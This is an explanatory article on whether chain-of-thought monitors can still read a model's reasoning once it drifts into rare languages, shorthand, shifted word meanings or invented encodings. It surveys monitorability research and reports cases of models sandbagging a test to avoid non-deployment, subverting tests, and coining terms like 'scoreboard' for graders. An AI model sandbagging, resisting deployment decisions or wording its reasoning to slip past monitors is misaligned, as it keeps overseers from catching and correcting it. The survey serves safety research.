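# Can chain-of-thought monitors read reasoning in obscure languages or invented encodings?

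## What a chain-of-thought monitor reads, and how reasoning can stop being readable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text is called the model's chain of thought, or CoT. A CoT monitor is a second model, or sometimes a person, that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The monitor has to understand what it reads, which is not a problem when the model reasons in plain English. But a model could come to reason in a rare or dead language, in its own shorthand, or in a code that no person has ever used, and it is not obvious how much a monitor would still catch.

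### How the text comes about

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Schulz (2025) describes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, the model reads everything written so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is further trained to write a long series of tokens before its answer. If a user asks how many eggs remain when five out of three dozen break, the model may write "three twelves make thirty-six" and then read "thirty-six" as part of the text when it picks the next token.

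Models do some of their reasoning by writing it out. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upward through a stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from most of the large developers, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. They liken the text to working memory.

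Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step, and a problem needs 1,000 steps, each using the result of the one before. The model must split the work into at least ten stretches and write something down at least nine times in between. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this idea measurable by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. Designs that feed internal results back into earlier layers can raise it.

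The argument establishes that the model has to write something, but not that it will write in English. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model might give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode. They expect otherwise because a model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which leaves it with a strong habit of using words as people do. Most of the disagreement about obscure languages and codes is about how durable that habit is and how much less a reader can understand when it weakens.

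The argument also covers hard tasks only. A model can multiply three by twelve without writing anything, and if it writes out the steps all the same, it does so from what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, as opposed to necessity. Schulz uses a similar distinction, due to Emmons and others, between a chain of thought that the model needs in order to reach its answer and one that may be a rationalisation after the fact. This bears directly on translation. Where the model needed the text, the information it used is in there somewhere, and a translator has something to recover. Where it did not, a flawless translation may recover only a story. (Some reasoning never reaches the page at all, and Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, track how hard a task a model can do in that way, its "no-CoT capability".)

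### What the monitor receives and returns

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, monitors that saw only the model's actions (its tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer), and monitors that saw everything. Each monitor had instructions naming the property to look for, such as whether the model had subverted the tests it was supposed to pass, and returned a verdict on that property. After a positive verdict, a developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. The monitor is usually one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, at the end, a human response.

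In one example from Guan and colleagues, the prompt told a model that its developers would not deploy it if they discovered that it had advanced cybersecurity knowledge, then gave it a multiple-choice question on the subject. The model's reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Anyone who saw only the answer would have seen a mistake. Across their tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only the actions, an advantage they could lose if the model reasoned in a different language.

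### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A text is legible if a reader can understand it, whether or not it is true. "Three twelves make thirty-seven" is wrong but legible. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that developers report legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), graded by a language model calibrated against human ratings. The score depends on whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning without outside help. This standard is sensible for users but strict for monitoring. A model that reasons in French for an English speaker would score badly, though a machine monitor could read the French with almost no extra difficulty.

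Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a researcher adds a remark to a question saying that a Stanford professor favours option D, and the model switches its answer from B to D. If the model then writes a legible derivation of D that never mentions the professor, its reasoning is unfaithful. Nobody can observe the underlying computation directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for instance, a predictor is given the model's answer and reasoning on one question and guesses the model's answer to an altered version. The score is how much the reasoning improves the guess.

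Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell, from the available evidence, what a model is doing or about to do. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French. The model is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French, even though the text may contain every necessary fact. A monitor that reads French would not have this problem. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, so reasoning in Sumerian may be monitorable for one monitor and not for another.

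In practice, too, reasoning can have some of these properties without others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about its security flaws, that model's final answer and the reference answer. For one of the models under review, the jury's verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material was readable enough, but the jury judged it badly. The sample is small (59 cases), and a better jury might do better, but the result shows a limit of translation, since even a perfect translator would only give a monitor readable reasoning, which this jury already had.

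### A score for monitors

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with a number they call g-mean². Take a collection of runs in which a model sometimes misbehaves. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent runs that it lets pass. Then:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 90 of 100 misbehaving runs and passes 95 of 100 innocent ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

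A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it catches all the misbehaviour but clears none of the honest work. Treating any chain of thought the monitor cannot read as suspect therefore helps only while unreadable reasoning is rare. If the model also does its honest work in the same unreadable form, the rule flags that work too, and the score falls to zero.

F1, a more familiar measure, combines the true positive rate (TPR) with precision, the share of the monitor's flags that are correct. F1 changes with the rate of misbehaviour, even if the monitor is exactly as good as before. With TPR and TNR both at 0.99, F1 is 0.99 when half of all runs misbehave but only about 0.66 when one run in a hundred does, while g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Models differ a good deal in how often they misbehave, so comparing them requires a measure that doesn't depend on that rate.

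Tests with hints, like the one about the professor, need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or about 71%. Guan and colleagues give a monitor the maximum sensitivity score if it detects the hint's influence in at least that share of the D answers.

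### Why training leaves the language free

Much of the training behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem, a program extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise (*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely, including their reasoning. In the egg problem, a chain of thought that ends in 31 earns 1 whether it is in clear English or cramped private notation, and one that ends in 30 earns 0 even if its English is clear. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says the procedure "reinforces any reasoning trace" that yields a correct answer. Because the reward doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, it doesn't correct the wording if it drifts, whether by chance or because shorter text takes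 less compute to generate.

The language is free to drift, but it won't necessarily do so. Schulz names two restraints. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from what they were before this stage of training. The model also still has to produce final answers that people understand, so maintaining a second, parallel language would be wasteful. Neither restraint fully prevents drift. The penalty, in particular, acts on which words the model uses and doesn't directly constrain what the model uses them to mean.

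### From French to a private code

Language drift is a gradual shift away from ordinary human language in the words, grammar or meanings a model uses in its reasoning. A monitor might also encounter text that is hard to read but hasn't drifted, such as a passage in Welsh. The table shows one line of harmless arithmetic in each of the main cases, roughly in order of how hard they are for a person to read without tools.

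| Case | The line | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Three twelves make thirty-six; take away five and thirty-one remain. | Nothing more |
| Another major language (French) | Trois fois douze font trente-six ; ôtez cinq, il reste trente et un. | Any translator |
| Mixed languages | Three mal zwölf font 36; take away fünf, il reste 31. | A translator that copes with switches in mid-sentence |
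| Low-resource language (Welsh) | Tri deuddeg yw tri deg chwech; tynnwch bump ac mae tri deg un ar ôl. | A translator that has learned from much less text |
| Dead language (Latin) | Ter duodeni sunt triginta sex; quinque demptis triginta unum restant. | Scholarship, since no native speakers survive |
| Private shorthand | tw3 36 / rm5 31 k | Other passages in the same shorthand |
| Familiar words, shifted meanings | Three lanterns gather thirty-six; let five sleep and thirty-one stand. | The suspicion that the words have changed |
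| Well-known encoding (base64) | MyoxMj0zNiAzNi01PTMx | The published rule |

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training language models. The most serious shortage is usually of parallel text, the same content in two languages, which a translator can learn from. Welsh and Latin are easier cases because both have dictionaries, grammars and a good deal of parallel text, whereas some dead languages survive only in a few hundred short inscriptions.

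Private shorthand has no dictionary, but its abbreviations often resemble the original words. A patient reader can guess that "rm" means "remove" and test the guess against the next line. Semantic drift, in which words shift in meaning, is harder to notice than shorthand or an unfamiliar language such as Welsh, because the text still looks normal. A monitor may therefore produce a fluent but mistaken reading with no sign that anything went wrong.

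Base64 is a public rule for rewriting computer data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The string in the table stands for "3*12=36 36-5=31". It looks like gibberish to a person, but a computer can decode it exactly and instantly, so for a machine monitor with the right tool it belongs near the top of the table, next to French.

The table has no row for the last and hardest case, an invented encoding, which is a way of writing that arose in training and has no human users or dictionary. Printing a sample next to its meaning would already start a dictionary. A reader can only infer what the code means from how the model uses it and what the model does next. The examples above also make reading look easier than it would be for a monitor, because they use arithmetic. Someone who knows the problem and the answer can work backwards through almost every line, but a monitor seeing a plan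 for the first time can't check its reading that way.

Schulz divides unreadable reasoning into three forms and believes the list is exhaustive. In linguistic drift, the model comes to use a new language or a new way of expressing concepts. In steganography, the text reads normally but carries a hidden meaning. In alien reasoning, the concepts themselves are foreign to the reader, as a proof in a very abstract branch of mathematics would be to a layperson. Obscure languages and invented encodings raise the problem of linguistic drift. Welsh and base64 don't strictly fit the definition, since no model invented them, but a monitor faces the same task of converting them into text it can read.

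Steganography is a different problem, because the monitor can read the text and has no reason to think it has missed anything. Obscure languages and invented encodings are harder to distinguish from alien reasoning. A translator can turn "triginta unum" into "thirty-one" because English already has a word for that number. But if a model has coined a term for an idea that no person has had, English has no word for it, and the monitor would have to learn the idea first.

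## The case that monitors will keep up

The most hopeful argument is that models will rarely invent encodings. On this view, a model still writes something close to the human text it first learned from after reinforcement learning. It may pick up shorthand or switch languages mid-sentence, but a monitor trained on the same wide range of text can read both without having to decipher a code.

### Teaching models a rare code

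Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, tested part of this view in 2025 by trying to teach models new codes. He further trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and some medium-sized internal Anthropic models on text in encodings that rarely appear on the internet. One of these encodings replaced each letter with a name from a fixed table. The training text did not pair encoded passages with their English translations. It contained about 80,000 sequences of roughly 50 tokens each, or 4 million tokens, and the models went through it 40 times, for a total of 160 million tokens.

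The models learned the code badly. They stayed poor at predicting the next token, and when Roger trained them on encoded questions followed by encoded answers, their answers mostly decoded to gibberish. The same training worked well for encodings common online, such as base64, and adding translation pairs made the rare ones easier to learn. Roger concluded that people overrate models' skill with codes because they usually try codes that already appeared, probably alongside translations, in the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

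He called the experiments quick and small, said he had not run them carefully and invited others to repeat them. He also tried codes that break text into tokens about as awkwardly as the names did, and the models found those much easier. He couldn't explain the difference and said he might have made a mistake. Later studies report similar limits, though. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that current language models struggle to reason in ciphered text. OpenAI found that current reasoning models have trouble reshaping their chains of thought on purpose, even when they know a monitor is reading, although larger models are better at it.

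All of these tests measure whether a model can adopt a way of writing that someone else chose. A critic of Roger's experiment objected that nobody had been worried about that. The worry is that some code might suit a model better than English because it grows out of associations the model already has, and that reinforcement learning would lead the model straight to it. A model's failure to learn an arbitrary table of names is weak evidence about whether it would develop a code like that.

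Roger agreed that his experiments could not rule this out, but argued that they made it less likely. If models had picked up arbitrary codes easily, he would have expected a few codes to be easier still. Since they didn't, he thought the typical code was probably harder than people had assumed, even if codes vary a great deal. He knew of no encoding that was both new and natural to a model, and saw no strong reason for one to exist. He said that a single example that models could learn without translations would move him a fair way towards the critic's position.

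The critic had no such example but described a gradual route, in which a model mixes its languages more and more finely and coins new words, until a team of polyglots would need hours to decipher the result. The argument made Roger think it slightly more plausible that within two years people would find chains of thought hard to understand. But he still expected other models to be able to follow them, because of how reinforcement learning works.

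### Why reinforcement learning teaches language slowly

In pretraining, a model given a text of 5,000 tokens makes 5,000 predictions and learns from each. Under RLVR, it may write 5,000 tokens and get back a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information and doesn't identify the tokens that helped.

Roger put rough sizes on the difference using two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V3, an ordinary language model, probably can't shrink much below 10 gigabytes without losing what it learned in training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, and Roger guessed that about 1 megabyte of R1-Zero's transcripts would carry everything this stage added. He estimated that V3's original training and the reinforcement learning each took very roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. These estimates imply that reinforcement learning added about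 one ten-thousandth as much information as the original training did for the same amount of computation.

The ratio affects how soon reinforcement learning could teach a model a new way of writing. One commenter assumed that reinforcement learning is only 100 times less efficient than pretraining and that a tenth of its effort goes toward new ways of writing. If pretraining needs 10²⁴ operations to teach a model its languages, reinforcement learning would need 100 × 10 × 10²⁴, or 10²⁷, and the commenter expected a run of that size within about a year. With Roger's ratio of 10,000, the same calculation gives 10²⁹. Another objection was that the size of a finished model's transcripts may be the wrong measure of what reinforcement learning taught it.

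The argument also has a gap, because a dictionary is small. Giving each of 10,000 words a new token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits per word, or about 20 kilobytes in total. Roger's megabyte could hold nearly fifty such dictionaries, so a shortage of information can't by itself rule out a new code. His experiment suggests that the main difficulty is learning to use a code fluently. The table of names had only one entry per letter, and the models still weren't fluent after 160 million tokens of training.

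Roger's other argument better explains why a code would have trouble getting started. A model both writes and reads its chain of thought. Suppose it writes an unfamiliar symbol in place of "thirty-six" in the middle of the egg problem. A few tokens later it needs that number, but it has never learned to read the symbol, so it is more likely to get the answer wrong, and training then makes the symbol rarer. Training also doesn't reward the model for learning to read a symbol that never appears. Roger called this a chicken-and-egg problem. As evidence, he noted that researchers had struggled to get even simple hidden codes to emerge in training set-ups that strongly encouraged them.

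The problem disappears for changes so small that the model can already read the result, such as dropping "the" or putting a phrase into Chinese. But then a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning can read the result too, and other models of similar ability probably can as well. The main argument that monitors will keep up is that the ways of writing training can reach most easily are also the easiest for a monitor to read. Roger was only somewhat worried about a model adopting an obscure encoding from a corner of the internet, because some people would already know it and a little extra training would probably turn a strong pretrained model into a translator. He thought a language known only to a single, heavily trained model that was scheming against its developers could be much harder to translate.

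Small changes can add up, however. A model that often coins words gets better at reading them, which makes it easier to coin more, and after enough rounds a copy of the original model might no longer understand the reasoning. Roger accepted that this could happen but expected it to take a long time, probably longer than the first reinforcement learning run of 10²⁸ operations. One reason is that the rounds must happen in sequence. A developer with more computers can collect more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes a long time to write, so the number of rounds grows much more slowly than computing power. He described this reasoning as hand-wavy. It also suggests only that the problem would take a long time to appear, and training runs keep growing.

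### A forecast with a date

Roger made a testable forecast from his view. He gave a probability of 0.7 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would understand the topics in at least 99% of the chains of thought from all ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. He excluded models deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

This forecast is demanding because it limits the monitors to models available in early 2025, which gives them no credit for later improvement. But it only covers whether they can identify topics, which makes it lenient. A monitor may recognize that a passage is about a software test without being able to tell whether the model plans to pass the test honestly or cheat on it. When a reader asked whether he meant that the three models would make effective monitors, Roger replied that he had chosen a simpler measure, which he considered a decent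 proxy. The critic who had raised the natural code made a related point, that a translator can follow the gist of a text and still miss important nuance.

The 1% allowance may also be larger than it looks. A developer whose models produce a million chains of thought a day could find 10,000 of them unreadable without contradicting the forecast. These failures would matter little if they were random, but a lot if they occurred mainly on long, difficult tasks, where a model most needs its chain of thought. The forecast runs to the end of 2026, and its hardest case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

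### Gibberish costs money

The model o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" in the middle of otherwise sensible reasoning. 1a3orn (2025) offers six possible explanations for such text in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*. One is that the model has found a better language for its work. Another is that the odd words are "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for by-products with no function of their own.

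Spandrels can arise because reinforcement learning assigns credit crudely. If a model happens to repeat a word just after a useful insight and then gets the answer right, training makes both the insight and the repetition more likely. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Deleting the odd words should reduce accuracy sharply if they belong to a working language, but hardly at all if they are spandrels.

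Spandrels cost money because developers pay for the computing behind every token. 1a3orn therefore argues that strange reasoning will tend to disappear as long as it is less efficient than English, since companies want to save money and a good training procedure favours reaching the answer with less waste. On this account, o3's habits are a flaw that better training will remove.

The argument does not apply to a private language that is more efficient than English. Many developers penalise long reasoning, which would reward such a language. 1a3orn therefore looked for one in hundreds of transcripts from open models. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty, abbreviates words as it works through long logic puzzles. In a puzzle about animals, it wrote "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". But for this kind of model, each of those abbreviations takes two tokens, while each full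 word takes one. A later passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the full words restored.

A model inventing a compressed language would be unlikely to produce one that takes up more room. 1a3orn's explanation is that the model imitates people's hurried notes, in which writing fewer letters does save effort. Fragments of Chinese in models' reasoning also fit this explanation, because they sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People who type Chinese by sound often make this mistake, but it is odd for a model, which doesn't type. These few passages show that text can look like early compression without saving anything, though they don't rule out that a length penalty could produce an efficient code.

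1a3orn also doubts that models need a new language yet. English already has many shades of meaning (a "robust" plan differs from a "reasonable" one), and 1a3orn asks why a model would build a separate code for them. The best human essayists pack far more into a sentence than models usually do, so a model under pressure to be brief could become much more concise without leaving English. When people invent notation, as they did for calculus, they normally add it to their existing language.

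Dense English can still be hard to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes reasoning that is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than in earlier models, with more jargon. It also reports illegible stretches in a few training environments. These findings count somewhat against the expectation that reasoning will become less strange as training improves.

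### The importance of a readable start

Some apparent gibberish comes from the computers running a model, not from its training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated an earlier researcher's test of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 using a different hosting company. The reasoning was far more legible, and the answers were more often right. The earlier researcher accepted that a faulty set-up had probably distorted the original result.

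R1's readable reasoning fits a wider pattern that nostalgebraist reports from long use of reasoning models. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other developers reason in something close to ordinary English. Some are more capable than o3, and some probably went through much more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning reliably destroyed legibility, at least one other developer should have ended up with reasoning as strange as o3's, simply by following an easy recipe without caring about legibility.

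nostalgebraist's proposed explanation is the starting point. Developers usually show a model examples of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. If the examples are readable, the model's first successful attempts are readable as well, and training strengthens what succeeded. Reinforcement learning then has no particular reason to move the model away from English. A model that starts from odd or unsettled reasoning can have its oddities strengthened in the same way.

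Anthropic's models offer a partial test. The company said it trained directly on the chain of thought in earlier Claude models but stopped with Claude 4.5, though it still began the newer models' training with reasoning written by their predecessors. If legibility depended on direct training, it should have declined after the change. nostalgebraist saw no decline and took this as support for the starting-point explanation.

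The test is less clean than it first appeared because Anthropic had accidentally let the system that assigns rewards see the chain of thought in some training episodes for several recent models. A critic argued that this exposure, rather than a good start, could have kept the reasoning readable, and that outsiders don't know what pressure most other companies apply. nostalgebraist replied that nobody should assume such pressure helps. OpenAI deliberately trained o3 on examples of good reasoning late in its development, and the model's repetitions seem to have increased.

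nostalgebraist's own conclusion is more modest than the slogan that models stay readable by default. There is little evidence about what makes reasoning more or less legible, and at present levels of ability the demands of the task probably don't settle the matter, so messy details of training do. That is encouraging in one way, since a developer who cares about legibility may be able to keep it cheaply. But a developer who takes no care could lose it by accident.

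### When training improves monitorability

Optimists argue that reinforcement learning does limited damage to monitorability, and it may even improve it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, and measured how monitorable they were during training. They rewarded the models only for correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

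They trained separate copies of each model for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (tasks such as writing a reply that obeys several stated constraints) or a mixture of these. In most tests, they planted misleading hints in questions and asked another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whether the reasoning showed that the hint had influenced the answer. They scored the verdicts with a version of g-mean². The table gives the change in that score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

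| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early in every row, although the training did not target it. The early column slightly overstates the effect because it compares the best score from the first 300 steps with the starting score, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. After step 300 the gains mostly shrank, and the mathematics score fell. Some losses are also not visible in the averages. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and considerably less so on code.

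Instruction-following data stood out among the four kinds of training data. After 600 steps on the other three, Xiong and colleagues trained the models for 600 more on instruction following alone. The best score for Qwen3-4B rose to 0.639, compared with 0.542 for a copy that never saw such data, and the smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. Gains in capability did not reliably have the same effect, since better performance on a subject sometimes went with lower monitorability.

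The result may not hold as well for the largest models. When Xiong and colleagues raised the smaller model's response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens during mathematics training, its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard problems gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. They suspect that the model solved too few of the hard problems to develop a consistent way of reasoning. If so, a stronger model might do better on the same problems. Still, leading developers train models for long periods on difficult problems and allow very long reasoning, and in this study a higher response limit and harder problems were both associated with lower scores.

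The cause of the gains is uncertain too. Scores rose as the models became more predictable and as their reasoning and answers relied more on the prompt. Scores did not rise with the answers' reliance on the reasoning, and if anything they fell. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends to the prompt more closely may mention them more often, whether or not its reasoning determines the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability" for this reason. As a check, they altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the model's answer changed with it. This measure agreed well with the main score on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but the agreement was inconsistent for the smaller model.

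The study also measured whether the reasoning revealed a hint, not whether its language was drifting. Its result is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers must make reasoning less informative from the start. It doesn't show whether a much larger model, after far more training, would still write its reasoning in words a monitor can read.

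## The case that reasoning will drift beyond its monitors

A monitor could lose track of a model's reasoning even if the model never invents a code. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*, Bronson Schoen, a researcher who has studied the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, argued that training on outcomes alone produces significant semantic drift unless developers take specific steps against it. Familiar words take on new meanings, and misbehaviour becomes harder to spot. Schoen said he was not predicting a "new alien language" or endless repetition of words such as "disclaim". He compared o3's reasoning before its safety training to the notes on his phone, written in a shorthand that had evolved over time and that probably nobody else could read.

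His main evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which he wrote with Jenny Nitishinskaya for OpenAI's alignment research blog. They found that during part of its reinforcement learning, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking or grading its work. Strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are easy to notice, but the researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms. A monitor looking for reasoning about graders could easily miss a remark about a scoreboard.

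Schoen also attributes the repeated strings almost entirely to later safety training. If he is right, the argument that gibberish wastes money and will therefore disappear applies to the repetitions but not to the shifted meanings, because a word costs no more to generate when its meaning changes. 1a3orn, who made the argument about waste, agreed that drift towards wording no better or worse than English is a separate threat, one 1a3orn had not argued against but thought unlikely.

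nostalgebraist raised a harder objection, which is that it isn't clear what would count against Schoen's view. Unreadable reasoning supports it, and when a model's reasoning is readable, Schoen can suppose that the developer trained for readability without saying so. Schoen replied that the same ignorance undercuts the opposite view. Both points seem right me­thodologically, and they leave the argument in need of cases where everyone knows what the training rewarded.

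### What could move the wording

Schulz lists several pressures that could make reasoning unreadable, and three of them bear directly on language. The simplest is that nobody rewards the model for being readable. Suppose that in the egg problem a model writes "take away five" 90% of the time and "let five sleep" the other 10%, and that it reaches the right answer in 80% of attempts with either wording. If q is the share of attempts with the plain wording, the expected reward is:

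0.8 × q + 0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.8

The reward is the same for every value of q, so it doesn't push the model toward either wording. Out of 100 attempts, about 72 with the plain wording and 8 with the odd wording will succeed, and a model trained on those 80 successes will still use the plain wording 90% of the time.

But training works on limited samples. In one batch, luck might produce 70 successes with the plain wording and 9 with the odd one, which raises the odd wording's share from 10% to about 11%. The next batch starts from there, and nothing pushes the share back toward 10%. If these chance steps average out to zero and continue until one wording disappears, the odd wording will replace the plain one in one run out of ten. Over thousands of words, some would almost certainly change, and different ones would change in each run.

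Length penalties push this otherwise aimless drift toward shorter wordings, and Schulz notes that developers have a strong incentive to use them because reasoning tends to grow longer as scores improve. Suppose the plain wording takes 12 tokens, the odd one takes 8, and each token lowers the reward by 0.01. The average reward is then 0.68 for the plain wording and 0.72 for the odd one. If each round of training multiplies a wording's share by its average reward and rescales the shares to total 100%, the odd wording overtakes the plain one after 39 rounds.

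Length penalties can greatly shorten reasoning. In *ExpThink* (2026), one such method cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600 over 364 training steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics rose to above 65%. A harsher setting cut them to below 500 tokens within 100 steps, and accuracy fell from about 55% to below 35%. The milder cut could come entirely from dropping repetition and needless checks, leaving the rest in plain English. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) supports this explanation for early training, when shorter responses are more often correct, but that relationship weakens as the penalty continues. Once the repetition and needless checks are gone, further cuts have to come from the reasoning or its wording. A denser language would then become useful, even if nobody wanted an unreadable model. Still, the shorthand that 1a3orn found in DeepSeek's model saved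 no tokens, so a length penalty doesn't automatically produce an efficient code. Schoen also expects some compression, but he considers shifted meanings the harder problem for a reader.

The other pressure Schulz describes comes from greater capability. The best way to reach an answer might use concepts that no person has. Rewards for good style would not prevent this, because a model could express those concepts in tidy English sentences. He expects this only at very high levels of capability, when human concepts hold the model back more than they help.

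### Two restraints and their limits

Many training methods now leave out the KL penalty, the usual name for Schulz's restraint on straying from the earlier model. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. *APO* (2025) shows why a developer might want to drop it. Without the penalty, a model that handles both images and text did better on reasoning at most stages of training, though it did worse on general tests.

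Older experiments suggest that the KL penalty matters, but that it protects grammar better than meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that agents first trained on natural language could diverge radically from it when the reward depended only on success at a task. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained models to describe pictures so that a partner could pick out the right one. Without a KL penalty, one of their methods produced no grammatical sentences. With the penalty, it produced sentences such as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but uses the wrong word, "on". These models were much smaller and weaker than today's, and they were writing to a partner, but grammatical sentences with the wrong meaning are close to what Schoen fears.

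Schulz's other restraint, the need for readable final answers, is stronger for some training tasks than for others. A model trained to write essays must produce a lot of ordinary prose. In mathematics, the reward may depend only on a final number, which a model can give after reasoning in any language.

### The comparison with isolated dialects

Schulz compares drift in a model's reasoning to the way isolated human populations come to speak differently. *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages* (2020) compares pairs of related languages and finds that, of five social and geographical factors, isolation had the largest effect on vocabulary turnover, greatly speeding up the loss of words and moderately speeding up the gain of new ones. In the Japonic family, which includes Japanese, *The geographical configuration of a language area influences linguistic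 diversity* (2019) finds that island varieties differ according to how long ago they separated, while mainland varieties, whose speakers stay in contact, differ gradually with distance. Population size may also matter. *Adapting the AIS for geographic and phylogenetic research on language change dynamics* (2026) cites the common expectation that a new usage spreads more easily through a small community.

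A model's chain of thought looks like an extreme case, since the community has one member, the model that both writes and reads the text. Islanders' language has to stay intelligible to their neighbours and learnable by their children, but a model's reasoning has to make sense only to the model, so in this respect the comparison may understate the danger.

In other respects, the island comparison overstates the case for drift. A model is more like an islander who trades in a mainland port every day, because it reads ordinary language in every prompt, usually replies in it, and starts its training on a huge amount of human text. Each new model also starts again from human text, though developers may then train it on its predecessor's reasoning, and 1a3orn expects this to pass odd habits from one generation to the next. Developers can also save copies of a model throughout training. Schoen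 and Nitishinskaya used such copies to follow words as their meanings changed, which historical linguists can rarely do with speakers. Island languages diverge over centuries, so the comparison doesn't show how far a model's language might move in a training run of a few weeks.

### A proof that drift has no ceiling

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the argument into mathematical form. They compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate complete worked examples, including their reasoning. For a prompt x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that human language assigns to reasoning z followed by answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the probability that the model assigns to the same text. They define the model's language drift as:

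LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible texts, and E_x means the average over prompts. The result is the KL divergence between human language and the model. It is zero if the two match exactly, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people write. Nobody can compute P, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that the human distribution, the training data and the trained models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

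Their first theorem is that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. For each prompt, take the reasoning that people would be least likely to write, and imagine a model π* that always writes it and then gives the right answer. Now blend this model with the starting model π₀:

π_n = (1 / (n + 1)) × π₀ + (n / (n + 1)) × π*

Suppose π₀ writes exactly as people do and answers correctly 60% of the time. With n = 9, the blend answers correctly 96% of the time, but ordinary reasoning is a tenth as likely as before, and drift is about ln 10, or 2.3. With n = 999,999, drift is about 13.8. Drift keeps growing with n, and the reward never falls.

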